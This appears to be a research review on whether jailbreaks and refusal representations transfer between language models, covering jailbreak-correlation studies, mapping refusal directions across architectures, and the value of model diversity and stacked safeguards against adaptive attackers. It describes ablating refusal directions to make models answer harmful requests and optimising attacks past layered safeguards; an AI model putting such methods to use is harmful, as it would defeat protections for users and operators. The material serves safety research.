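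The judge made many errors, but they do not seem to explain the gap either. It put average vulnerability at 53%, which a correction based on human labels lowered to 28%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was still higher for twins (0.635) than for same-recipe pairs (0.479). The difference has a wide margin of error, but it is clearly positive.

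### Strong prompts and the transfer ratio

The transfer ratios of 0.994, 0.931 and 0.919 seem to contradict the paper's title. (The last is 0.918 without the recipe used for most of the extra tests.) To compute each ratio, the researchers took the 10% of prompts to which the first model was most vulnerable and divided the second model's average vulnerability on them by the first model's. They chose the prompts using half of the first model's answers and scored it on the other half, so that lucky successes would not count twice. A ratio of 0.931 means that a model from another run of the same recipe complied with these prompts about 7% less often than the first.

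The ratio is high because a model's strongest prompts are mostly strong against every model in the study. If the second model's results were unrelated to the first's, the ratio would be about 0.55, since the judge found that models complied 53% of the time across all prompts and nearly always on the tenth of prompts that worked best against them.

An average over 322 prompts can also hide large differences on a few of them. Suppose ten prompts each succeed 95% of the time on the first model. If nine do equally well on the second model and the tenth succeeds only 30% of the time, the ratio is still 0.93. The title concerns which prompts work across the whole set, including those of middling strength, whose results can vary more between separate runs. The two results can therefore both be true, because a very strong prompt works almost as well on another model even though one model's weak points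 are an imperfect guide to another's.

The second row of the table comes closer to the control that premise 1 needs. It uses 1,212 prompts, each putting one of 300 harmful requests into one of the 91 templates. For each model, the researchers estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The correlation barely fell for twins but roughly halved for separate runs. Much of the agreement between separately pretrained models therefore came from some templates being stronger and some requests being harder to refuse. The remaining correlation of 0.365 between models with different recipes may still partly reflect prompt strength, because some templates may work especially well with some requests on any model.

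### How much the data matter

Shared data may still matter even though changing recipes had a small effect. The 25 recipes draw on overlapping collections of web text, and all 150 models had the same design, tokens and safety training. The cross-recipe pairs therefore show the effect of selecting and filtering the data differently, not of training on unrelated text. The recipe had more influence on how often a model broke, accounting for an estimated 49% of the variation in average vulnerability, though the margin of error runs from 12% to 70%.

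Safety data had a much larger effect on which prompts worked. The researchers retrained three base models using one recipe, but replaced the safety examples in the fine-tuning data with those from the five other public datasets. They left the rest of the fine-tuning data and the later preference optimisation unchanged.

| What the two models share | All jailbreaks | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
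|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Recipe and safety data, but not the run | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Pretraining run, but not safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Recipe only | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Measured by corrected correlations, two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data were less alike than two models from separate runs with the same safety data. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they now limit their claim about the importance of the pretraining run to models with the same post-training.

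Nearly all of this effect came from the WildJailbreak prompts. The original safety data included training examples from the same collection, and the replacement removed them. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, models from one run still agreed closely after the change. Shared safety data therefore seem to give models the same strengths and gaps mainly on prompts that resemble the training examples. If two companies used the same public dataset, their models could both resist or fall to such prompts for this reason, without having independently converged on a representation of refusal. But the evidence comes from one recipe and one replacement set.

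The study also traced part of the difference between runs to the refusal signal. For each prompt, the researchers recorded how far a model's activations moved along its refusal direction late in the network, just before it answered. They then set the activations of a model from another run of the same recipe to the corresponding value along its own refusal direction. Across 12 tests, this closed 49% of the gap between the correlation for separate runs and the correlation for twins. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike.

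About half of the difference between these runs depended on how strongly each prompt activated refusal. Two models could refuse by the same mechanism and still be jailbroken by different prompts, because the earlier computation that turns a prompt into a refusal signal differs between them.

### A baseline for comparing developers

Studies of transfer between companies' models lack a baseline like 0.811, the correlation between separate runs of the same training. Suppose two companies' models had a correlation of 0.6 across a set of jailbreaks. If separate runs of the same training had a correlation of 1, this would suggest that the companies' models differed considerably. But if two runs of one company's training reached only 0.8, half of the shortfall from 1 would be unrelated to differences between the companies.

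One also needs the correlation that unrelated models would have merely because some prompts are strong. Call this $r_0$, and let $r_1$ be the correlation between separate runs of the same training. A score for how alike two developers' models are is then

$$s = \frac{r - r_0}{r_1 - r_0}$$

With $r = 0.6$, $r_0 = 0.4$ and $r_1 = 0.8$, the score is 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identically trained models. If $r_0$ is 0.6 instead, the score is 0, even though the raw correlation $r$ is the same.

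The figures from the 150 models can't serve directly as $r_0$ and $r_1$ for commercial models, because cross-recipe pairs share too much training to count as unrelated. The correlation for separate runs also differs between WildJailbreak and HarmBench, so the baselines must come from the same prompts and the same judge as the comparison between developers. Size may matter too: the gap between twins and same-recipe pairs also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but nobody has measured it in a model as large as the commercial ones.

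OLMo 2 1B, released by the research institute Ai2, is the same size as the study's 150 models. Its pretraining data came mostly from one of the 25 recipes, and the study largely copied its post-training. Yet its correlation with the 150 models averaged only 0.636. Someone who saw a similar figure for two companies' models could easily mistake it for evidence that they had learned to refuse in very different ways.

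Measuring $r_1$ for a large model would require pretraining it at least twice. The study cites ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that took about 15,000 chip-hours each, and leading commercial models would take far more. Repeating only the safety training takes less computation, but it would produce twins, whose correlation is too high a standard for separately pretrained models. The same problem affects the similarities between models from one company in the public competitions, because those models may share a pretrained base or come from separate runs, and outsiders often can't tell which.

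## Whether one model's refusal direction works in another

The most direct test of premise 3 is to transfer the refusal direction from one model to another and see whether it still controls refusal there. Comparing jailbreaks is an indirect way to find out whether two models represent refusal alike, because a jailbreak may work on both models only because the prompt is strong or the target is weak. Transferring the direction doesn't depend on any attack, so neither of these can explain the result.

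Copying a refusal direction number by number from one model to another should fail, because separately trained models use different coordinates. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports results consistent with this for models that write by filling in masked words over several passes. Their own refusal directions worked well, but an intervention from a different class of model had no measurable effect on refusal. Testing whether a direction transfers therefore requires a map from one model's activation space to the other's.

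### Maps between activation spaces

To fit a map, researchers give both models the same prompts and record the activations. Let each column of $X_s$ be the source model's activation on one prompt, and let the same column of $X_t$ be the target model's. Ridge regression then finds the matrix

$$W = \arg\min_W \|W X_s - X_t\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

where the second term discourages large entries. Multiplying the source's refusal direction $r_s$ by $W$ gives a direction in the target's space. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues established in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025) that learned maps can carry steering directions in this way, as Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) note in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*.

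Such a success proves little about sharing, however, because the map is so flexible. An activation has thousands of dimensions. If there are fewer prompts than dimensions, $W$ can usually send every source activation almost exactly to the matching target activation. Because $W$ is linear, it then does the same to differences between averages:

$$W(\bar h_s^{\text{harm}} - \bar h_s^{\text{safe}}) \approx \bar h_t^{\text{harm}} - \bar h_t^{\text{safe}}$$

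The map that carries a direction from the source model to the target can create the target's refusal direction from whatever direction the source model had. Bosco and Srinivasan found that even random source directions, after passing through a ridge map, could have a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

A rotation has much less freedom. The best-fitting one, the Procrustes solution, is

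$$R = UV^{T}, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^{T} = X_t X_s^{T}$$

is the singular value decomposition of the product on the right. $R$ must keep every length and angle, so it can match the source's activations closely to the target's only if the models already have the same arrangement (the middle of the three grades of sameness). Bosco and Srinivasan therefore base their main claim on rotations.

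### From transformers to other architectures

Nearly all well-known chat models are transformers, which use attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether models without attention represent refusal in the same way. They took directions from two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and transferred them to three other kinds of model. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model that updates its summary by a different rule, and Zamba2 combines state-space layers with attention.

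Bosco and Srinivasan first tested a harm detector, a simple classifier that scores activations as harmful or harmless. They used a rotation to carry it from Llama into Falcon-Mamba, where it separated harmful and harmless prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. They then left one category of harm at a time out of the fitting and tested on that category. On discrimination, the hardest category, the carried detector scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own detector scored 0.78. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with the two models' activations coming from different prompts, the carried detector's score fell to 0.33, worse than guessing.

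Since a model may not use what a detector can read, Bosco and Srinivasan also removed the carried refusal direction from the target's activations and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests:

| Target model | Source | No change | Carried direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
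| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the carried direction worked about as well as removing the model's own, which gave 41.5%. The RWKV-6 result is harder to interpret because removing a random direction also produced many harmful answers. The map does not seem to be the cause, since the carried direction had a cosine of 1.00 with RWKV-6's own. RWKV-6 appears to be easily disturbed at the point where the experimenters intervened. When they pushed its activations there in a random direction in another test, a jailbreak's success rate rose from 47.5% to 82.5%.

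The random directions are also a weaker control than they look, because Bosco and Srinivasan first removed any component along the target's refusal direction from each one. The control is a fair test of whether any disturbance of this size breaks refusal, but it cannot show whether the map would turn an unrelated source direction into the target's refusal direction.

Rotations succeeded only when they mapped the refusal direction from a transformer into a model of another kind. When Bosco and Srinivasan mapped it from Falcon-Mamba into Mistral instead, removing the mapped direction left only 3% of the answers coherent, so they do not count that result. With flexible maps, the mapped direction worked both ways in all three pairs of models they tried.

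### Where the direction must be read

Each layer of these models adds its own contribution to a running total, the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan found that it matters whether one computes the refusal direction from a layer's contribution or the total.

One experiment steered Falcon-Mamba and Mistral towards refusal during a jailbreak that succeeded 98% of the time on both. A direction computed from the new contributions to each model's running total cut the success rate to 6% on Falcon-Mamba and 15% on Mistral. Applying the same direction at the same strength to the running total instead gave rates of 6% and 23%, which is not a statistically clear difference. A direction computed from the running total worked much less well, leaving the jailbreak's success rates at 100% and 48%, and tended to make the models write broken text. In this experiment, where the direction was computed mattered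 more than where it was applied.

A likely reason is that the running total mixes the current layer's output with the outputs of earlier layers. But directions computed from the total also worked in Falcon-Mamba and Llama over a narrow range of weak pushes, and Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions in the total. An experiment could miss a shared direction by reading it in the wrong place, so for premise 3, a failure to transfer refusal between models is weaker evidence than a success.

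### What harmful prompts add to the fit

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation cannot create the target's refusal direction, and that the rotation's success proves the models share the representation. But they fitted the rotation on harmful and harmless prompts, so the fit already used the distinction they then transferred, which weakens the argument.

Suppose that half the prompts are harmful. After centring, each source activation is $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}d_s$ plus a remainder, where $d_s$ is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and each target activation is $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}d_t$ plus a remainder. The matrix that determines the rotation is then

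$$X_t X_s^{T} = n\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\, d_t\, d_s^{T} + C\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $C$ measures how the remainders vary together. If the two models have nothing in common except that each separates harmful from harmless prompts, $C$ is close to zero. The first term then dominates, and the best rotation turns $d_s$ straight onto $d_t$. A rotation can always turn one direction onto another. What it cannot do is match many directions at once unless the angles between them agree.

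The almost perfect match in these experiments seems to come more from the fitting method than from the models. The cosine between the carried direction and Falcon-Mamba's own reached 0.998 only after Bosco and Srinivasan rescaled every dimension of both spaces to the same spread. On the raw activations, it was 0.68 for the direction carried from Llama and 0.35 for the one from Mistral, and removing the carried direction barely changed Falcon-Mamba's answers. Rescaling was reasonable because a few dimensions with very large values otherwise dominate the fit. But rescaling each dimension separately stretches the space unevenly, so the overall map between the models is no longer a pure rotation, and the match doesn't establish that their activations are arranged in the same way.

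The test with mismatched pairs does not remove the doubt. If the shuffle paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, as the drop to 0.33 suggests, it broke the match between classes as well as between individual prompts. A better control would shuffle the prompts only within each class. If the detector still worked, that would suggest that fitting the rotation requires only that the classes match.

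The result on held-out categories doesn't settle the question either. Bosco and Srinivasan reason that if the map had merely found the target's own direction, the mapped detector's performance would not reflect which categories are hard for the target. That seems backwards. If the map turns the source's detector into something close to the target's own, both detectors will do well and badly on the same categories.

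Better evidence comes from an experiment with very few labels. Bosco and Srinivasan used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts either to fit a map from Llama to Falcon-Mamba or to compute a direction in Falcon-Mamba itself. They then tested both directions on a category of harm absent from those prompts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the direction mapped from Llama caught 74.2% of the harmful prompts, and the one computed in Falcon-Mamba caught 62.8%. The mapped direction should have had no advantage if the map had only reproduced what the labelled prompts revealed about Falcon-Mamba, so something Llama had learned about harm was also useful in Falcon-Mamba.

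A pure rotation preserves angles, so comparing angles between models provides another check. A roleplay jailbreak adds a persona component to the activations, and Bosco and Srinivasan measured its cosine with the refusal direction. Computed from the new contributions to the activations, the cosine was −0.30 in two Mamba models and −0.49 in RWKV-6, compared with −0.11 in Mistral and 0.08 in Llama. Computed from the running totals, it was strongly positive in the two transformers. No pure rotation could map both the persona and the refusal direction exactly from Llama to RWKV-6. The difference also affected whether a defense worked. Strengthening refusal while suppressing the persona cut roleplay's success on Falcon-Mamba from 81.5% to 17.5%, but this failed on RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

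### Maps fitted on harmless text

Fitting the map without harmful prompts avoids this problem. The map then can't be fitted to where the target separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the refusal direction carries over only if it relates to ordinary text in a similar way in both models.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested whether one model's refusal direction could suppress refusals in another. They used about a thousand general instructions to fit maps between the activations of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, covering all 42 ordered pairs. They then tested the transferred directions on three collections of harmful requests. Their map suppressed refusals far more effectively than simpler maps did, which suggests that the effect depended on a good correspondence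 between the models and not just on disturbing the second model. Because the map was a small neural network that mixed several layers, the study is evidence that the models share a refusal direction, but not that they arrange it in the same way. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, reports that refusal interventions transferred from one model to another sharply lowered refusal across eight pairs of models, in one case from 98% to 2%.

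Other concepts give an idea of how much a map fitted on neutral text usually preserves. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps on encyclopedia sentences between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment. They distinguished two uses of a direction that need different maps. A steering direction $\delta_A$ is a movement in model A's space, so it goes forward to model B as $M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$. A detector $w_A$ instead scores an activation, and to apply it to model B one first has to bring B's activation $h_B$ back into A's space:

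$$w_A \cdot (M_{B\to A}\, h_B) = (M_{B\to A}^{T}\, w_A)\cdot h_B$$

The carried detector is therefore $M_{B\to A}^{T}\, w_A$. If the map is a pure rotation between spaces of equal size, the two rules give the same result, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.

Detectors mapped from another model kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own detectors had. Steering directions mapped from another model kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the detectors in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models seem to be more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it affects their behaviour, though Sadeghi and Becker caution that the maps may account for some of the loss.

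Their third concept comes closest to refusal. They computed a direction for questions that a model could not answer correctly, most of which it declined to answer. Detectors carried to another model kept 89% to 96% of their advantage, but steering with a carried direction produced only 30% to 79% of the extra "I don't know" answers that the target model's own direction produced. By contrast, Bosco and Srinivasan's refusal direction lost nothing when carried to Falcon-Mamba. The models and concepts differ, but the comparison strengthens the suspicion that the harmful prompts in Bosco and Srinivasan's fit partly explain this result.

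*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests ordinary concepts more strictly, by fitting a rotation on the directions of some words and then steering with a word left out of the fit. It concludes that the representations in language and vision models match approximately up to a rotation. Leaving refusal out of the fit in the same way would fairly test whether a rotation can map one model's refusal direction onto another's.

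### Carrying harm into image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, carried a safety direction from a language model into image generators, using rotations fitted only on harmless data (27,000 captions and sentences). They computed the direction from 1,000 pairs of descriptions that differed only in some unsafe detail, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse in the same place. They then applied it in the part of the generator that reads the prompt, to steer away from unsafe content.

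The table gives the share of images that automated detectors judged unsafe, out of 4,703 prompts, when the direction came from Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random direction | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Generator's own safety direction | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Direction carried by rotation | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
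| Direction carried by ridge map | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |

The rotation did better than the generator's own direction everywhere, which is odd if it only recovered that direction. Damage to the images partly explains this. On Z-Image-Turbo, the rotation raised a standard measure of distance from reference pictures from 31.7 to 73.5, while the generator's own direction raised it to 42.1. Even a random direction removed almost half of the unsafe images on that model.

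The evidence from Flux1-Schnell is cleaner, because a random direction had little effect there and the rotated direction harmed image quality no more than the generator's own direction did. A rotation fitted only on harmless text therefore transferred a direction for unsafe content from one model to another. This answers the objection to Bosco and Srinivasan's fit, but for unsafe content rather than refusal.

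Steering changes the pictures that the generators in this experiment produce. These generators do not decline requests, and the part of Flux that Poppi and colleagues steered is a text encoder that was never trained to refuse as chat models are. Poppi and colleagues also used the method to remove celebrities and trademarks from pictures, computing directions from captions with and without the names Taylor Swift or Adidas. That the method works as readily for brand names as for violence is evidence that models share concepts, and harm may be just one of them.

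### Harm learned in pretraining or refusal learned later

The same doubt applies to the language models. Bosco and Srinivasan transferred between models a difference of averages that mixes harm with refusal. Removing that direction makes a model comply whether the direction represents refusal itself or the harm that the model must recognize before it refuses.

One of their models, Codestral-Mamba, represents harm but rarely refuses. It writes computer code and has had only light safety training. A classifier on its activations distinguished harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but steering along the difference between its activations on the two kinds of prompt never produced a refusal at any strength that left the text readable. The model had hardly any refusal behavior for its representation of harm to trigger. Harmful prompts could also be distinguished from harmless ones in the activations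 of five base Mamba models, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99.

Arditi and colleagues looked for chat models' refusal directions in the base models they were built from, which have had no safety training. A base model and its chat model have nearly the same coordinates, so a direction found in one can be tested in the other without a map between them. The base models do not refuse harmful prompts, but their activations on those prompts still aligned strongly with the chat model's refusal direction, while their activations on harmless prompts did not. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training connects refusal to a representation that already exists, rather than building the direction from scratch.

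*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether a direction computed in the base model controls refusal in the chat model, and found that it does so only to a limited extent. The paper concludes that post-training changes the refusal direction. It also cites earlier work in which base models refused some harmful requests and the chat model's direction controlled refusal in the base model. The asymmetry suggests that safety training adds something that the base model's direction lacks. It could also be a measurement error, since a direction computed from a model that seldom refuses may control refusal poorly, as the Bashkir direction did in Qwen.

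There is good evidence that separately trained models share a representation of harm, which a fairly simple map can carry from one model to another. They may share it because they were trained on some of the same web text. The evidence that they share a representation of refusal is weaker. The result from Sudakov and colleagues is the most relevant because their map was not trained on refusal data, but they too transferred a difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

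Two changes to these experiments would help to separate harm from refusal. First, researchers could transfer a direction computed by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered, like the one that Gupta, Saha and colleagues used within single models. They should probably compute it in a late layer, where *HARC* found the harmfulness and refusal directions furthest apart. Second, they could transfer the ordinary direction from another developer's base model into a chat model. If it controlled refusal there as effectively as a direction from a chat model did, the source model would not have needed any training in refusal, and the shared concept would be harm.

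## What transfer implies for defences built on model diversity

Premise 4 is that using different models protects little against adversarial prompts. The protection depends on how often one prompt defeats several models and on how an operator combines them, so a shared representation of harm or refusal would not settle whether the premise is true. An operator can give different users different models, pick a model at random for each request, require several models to approve each request, or run a separate classifier beside a single model.

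### What different weaknesses are worth

Suppose the 100 attacks from the earlier example are tried on two models, A and B. If the models have the same weaknesses, the same twenty attacks succeed 80% of the time on both, and the other eighty succeed 5% of the time. If they have different weaknesses, twenty attacks succeed 80% of the time on A, a different twenty succeed 80% of the time on B, and each model's other eighty succeed 5% of the time. In both cases, the average success rate against each model is 20%.

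| | Same weaknesses | Different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users whose model breaks | 20% | 20% |
| A random attack breaks both models | 13% | 1.75% |
| A random attack breaks at least one model | 27% | 38.25% |
| The best attack breaks a randomly chosen model | 80% | 42.5% |
| The best attack breaks both models | 64% | 4% |

Giving half the users model A and half model B does not change the average share of users affected by an attack, but it makes it less likely that all of them are affected at once. This helps against a prompt injection on a popular web page, which could otherwise hijack every assistant that reads it. However, diversity makes jailbreaking easier, because someone who wants a harmful answer can try both models and needs only one to comply. Different weaknesses therefore raise the chance of success from 27% to 38.25%.

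In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of shared failure in hiring. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 75% if all the firms had used one model, and 0.3% if their rankings had been unrelated. Using different models therefore prevented most of the shared rejections, but left far more than unrelated rankings would have. Some of the remaining rejections were correct, since every firm should reject an applicant who is clearly unsuited to the job.

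Picking a model at random for each request stops an attacker from tuning an attack to a known target. This lowers the best attack's chance of succeeding on the first try from 80% to 42.5% if the models have different weaknesses, but doesn't lower it at all if they have the same ones.

Retries undo much of this. If the model is chosen at random for each try, an attack that is strong against only one of the two models has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and there are now forty such attacks instead of twenty. Averaged over all 100 attacks, the chance of success within five tries is 51%, compared with 38% against a single fixed model. Random choice therefore helps only if the operator limits retries or keeps each user on the same model.

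### Stacked models

Different weaknesses help most when an attack has to fool every model. With the same weaknesses, the chance that a random attack fools two models is

$$0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.13$$

and for three models it is 0.1025. If the models failed independently, the figures would be 0.04 and 0.008. Adding a second model stops about a third of the attacks that fool the first, but a third model stops only about a fifth of those that remain, because nearly all of them are strong attacks.

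A majority vote is worse. With three models, an attack that succeeds against each model 80% of the time succeeds against at least two of them 90% of the time. The vote stops most weak attacks, but the overall attack success rate falls only from 20% to 18.5%.

Engineers met the same problem in software decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a vote on their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, now that language models have made programs easy to write.

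The method's promised reliability rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs that programmers might write which fail on the input $x$. For two programs drawn at random from that population, the chance that both fail is

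$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the value under independence. The second is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. In the example, where the inputs are attacks, $\theta$ has mean 0.2 and variance 0.09, which gives the 0.13 above ($0.2^2 + 0.09$).

The programs in this theory are developed independently and share only the task. On any given input, they fail independently of one another. Their failures are correlated across inputs only because some inputs are hard for all of them. Stacked language models could fail together for the same reason without sharing any representation of refusal, so premise 4 could be true even if premise 3 is false.

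Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs are less likely to both fail than if their failures were independent. When A and B have different weaknesses, the covariance is −0.0225, and the chance that both fail drops from 4% to 1.75%. So an operator should look for models whose hard cases differ, which is a stricter requirement than buying from two companies.

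Making each version of a program more reliable can also make the versions more alike, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines for debugging. Something similar may happen with language models if developers all train against the same published jailbreaks. Each model would resist more attacks, but the attacks that still worked might work on every model.

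### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

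Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on only about 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs more than one program failed, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Programs from both universities contained the same mistakes, so shared teaching is an unlikely cause. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, or that shared mistakes are the ones most likely to survive testing.

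Four of the programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ. This mistake made their programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, yet only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Other programmers overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The same flaw can therefore make two programs fail on almost entirely different inputs, or make one fail only where the other does, depending on the rest of each program. Two language models could likewise share a weakness in how they refuse and still break on different prompts.

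Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The researchers rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for this one problem, and said that using several versions might still give the required reliability if engineers allowed for common failures.

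### Attacks on the whole combination

Tests on random inputs understate the risk, because an attacker chooses the inputs. The best attack therefore matters more than the average one, and against two models with the same weaknesses it succeeds 64% of the time rather than 13%. The attacker can also build new attacks against the combination.

Low transfer between models does not protect a system that combines them from an attacker who optimises against all of them at once. Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks rarely transferred between vision-language models, but an image optimised against eight of them together worked on all eight. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes the same problem in earlier research on combined classifiers, where an attacker who targets something the classifiers share can defeat them all with the effort of defeating one. It also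 reports that defences that withstood a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once somebody optimised against the deployed system.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B. One was a guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Two were simple classifiers on Vicuna's activations. The others were two filters for odd-looking text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers. The attacker knew about each safeguard and searched for prompts that got past it.

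Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of 100 harmful requests. All seven safeguards together cut this to 2%, but the guard model alone cut it to 3%. The other six together cut it to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. When those six were tested separately, all of them failed on the same 47% of requests, so one would have expected the attack to succeed on 47% when they were combined. Four pairs of safeguards were also tested, and none did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

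The safeguards' common failures mostly came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, much as Eckhardt and Lee would predict, rather than from a shared blind spot. The correlations between the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguard correlated at 0.62. Adjusting for how readily Vicuna answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation.

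However, the experiment is a poor test of combining strong safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts, and four let nearly all of the prompts through untouched. Two safeguards that never intervene will always fail together, however they are built. The guard model blocked almost every prompt, which left too few failures to measure how they correlate with those of other safeguards.

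### How often language models make the same mistakes

Other studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary, non-adversarial tasks. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture by about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

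*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. If that holds for refusal, using the best models from several companies is a poor way to avoid shared weaknesses.

Panels of models that judge other models' answers come closer to a stacked defence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\phi = 0.39$. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

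$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

This number cannot exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges are added. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Part of this may be because the models read the instructions more strictly than the annotators did. When all nine models were wrong, about half of the errors were ones where the models saw a contradiction and most people saw none. Shared misreadings would still matter for a panel of safety checkers, but a clearer policy might fix them.

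*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten judges carried as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. As a baseline, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Changing the model therefore lowers the correlation by about a third compared with retraining the same one, which helps but leaves most of the shared errors in place.

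These correlations show what "protects little" would mean in numbers. If two safeguards each miss a share $p$ of attacks and their misses have correlation $\phi$, both miss

$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p)$$

If two models each miss one attack in ten, as in the earlier example, both miss 3.2% of attacks when the correlation is 0.24 and 4.5% when it is 0.39. The second safeguard would then stop more than half of the attacks that got past the first, but far fewer than the nine in ten it would stop if their errors were independent. Premise 4 would be too strong as a general rule. But the correlations come from ordinary mistakes, and a determined attacker would look for prompts on which both safeguards fail.

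### The price in refused requests

Each model added to a defence can block harmless requests as well as attacks. If two models each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests and either can block a request, the pair refuses 5% when their mistakes fall on the same requests, 9.75% when their mistakes are independent and 10% when they never overlap. Correlation between the models weakens the defence against attacks, but it also means that fewer harmless requests are refused. Two models that differ greatly in what they refuse give more protection partly because they refuse more requests overall.

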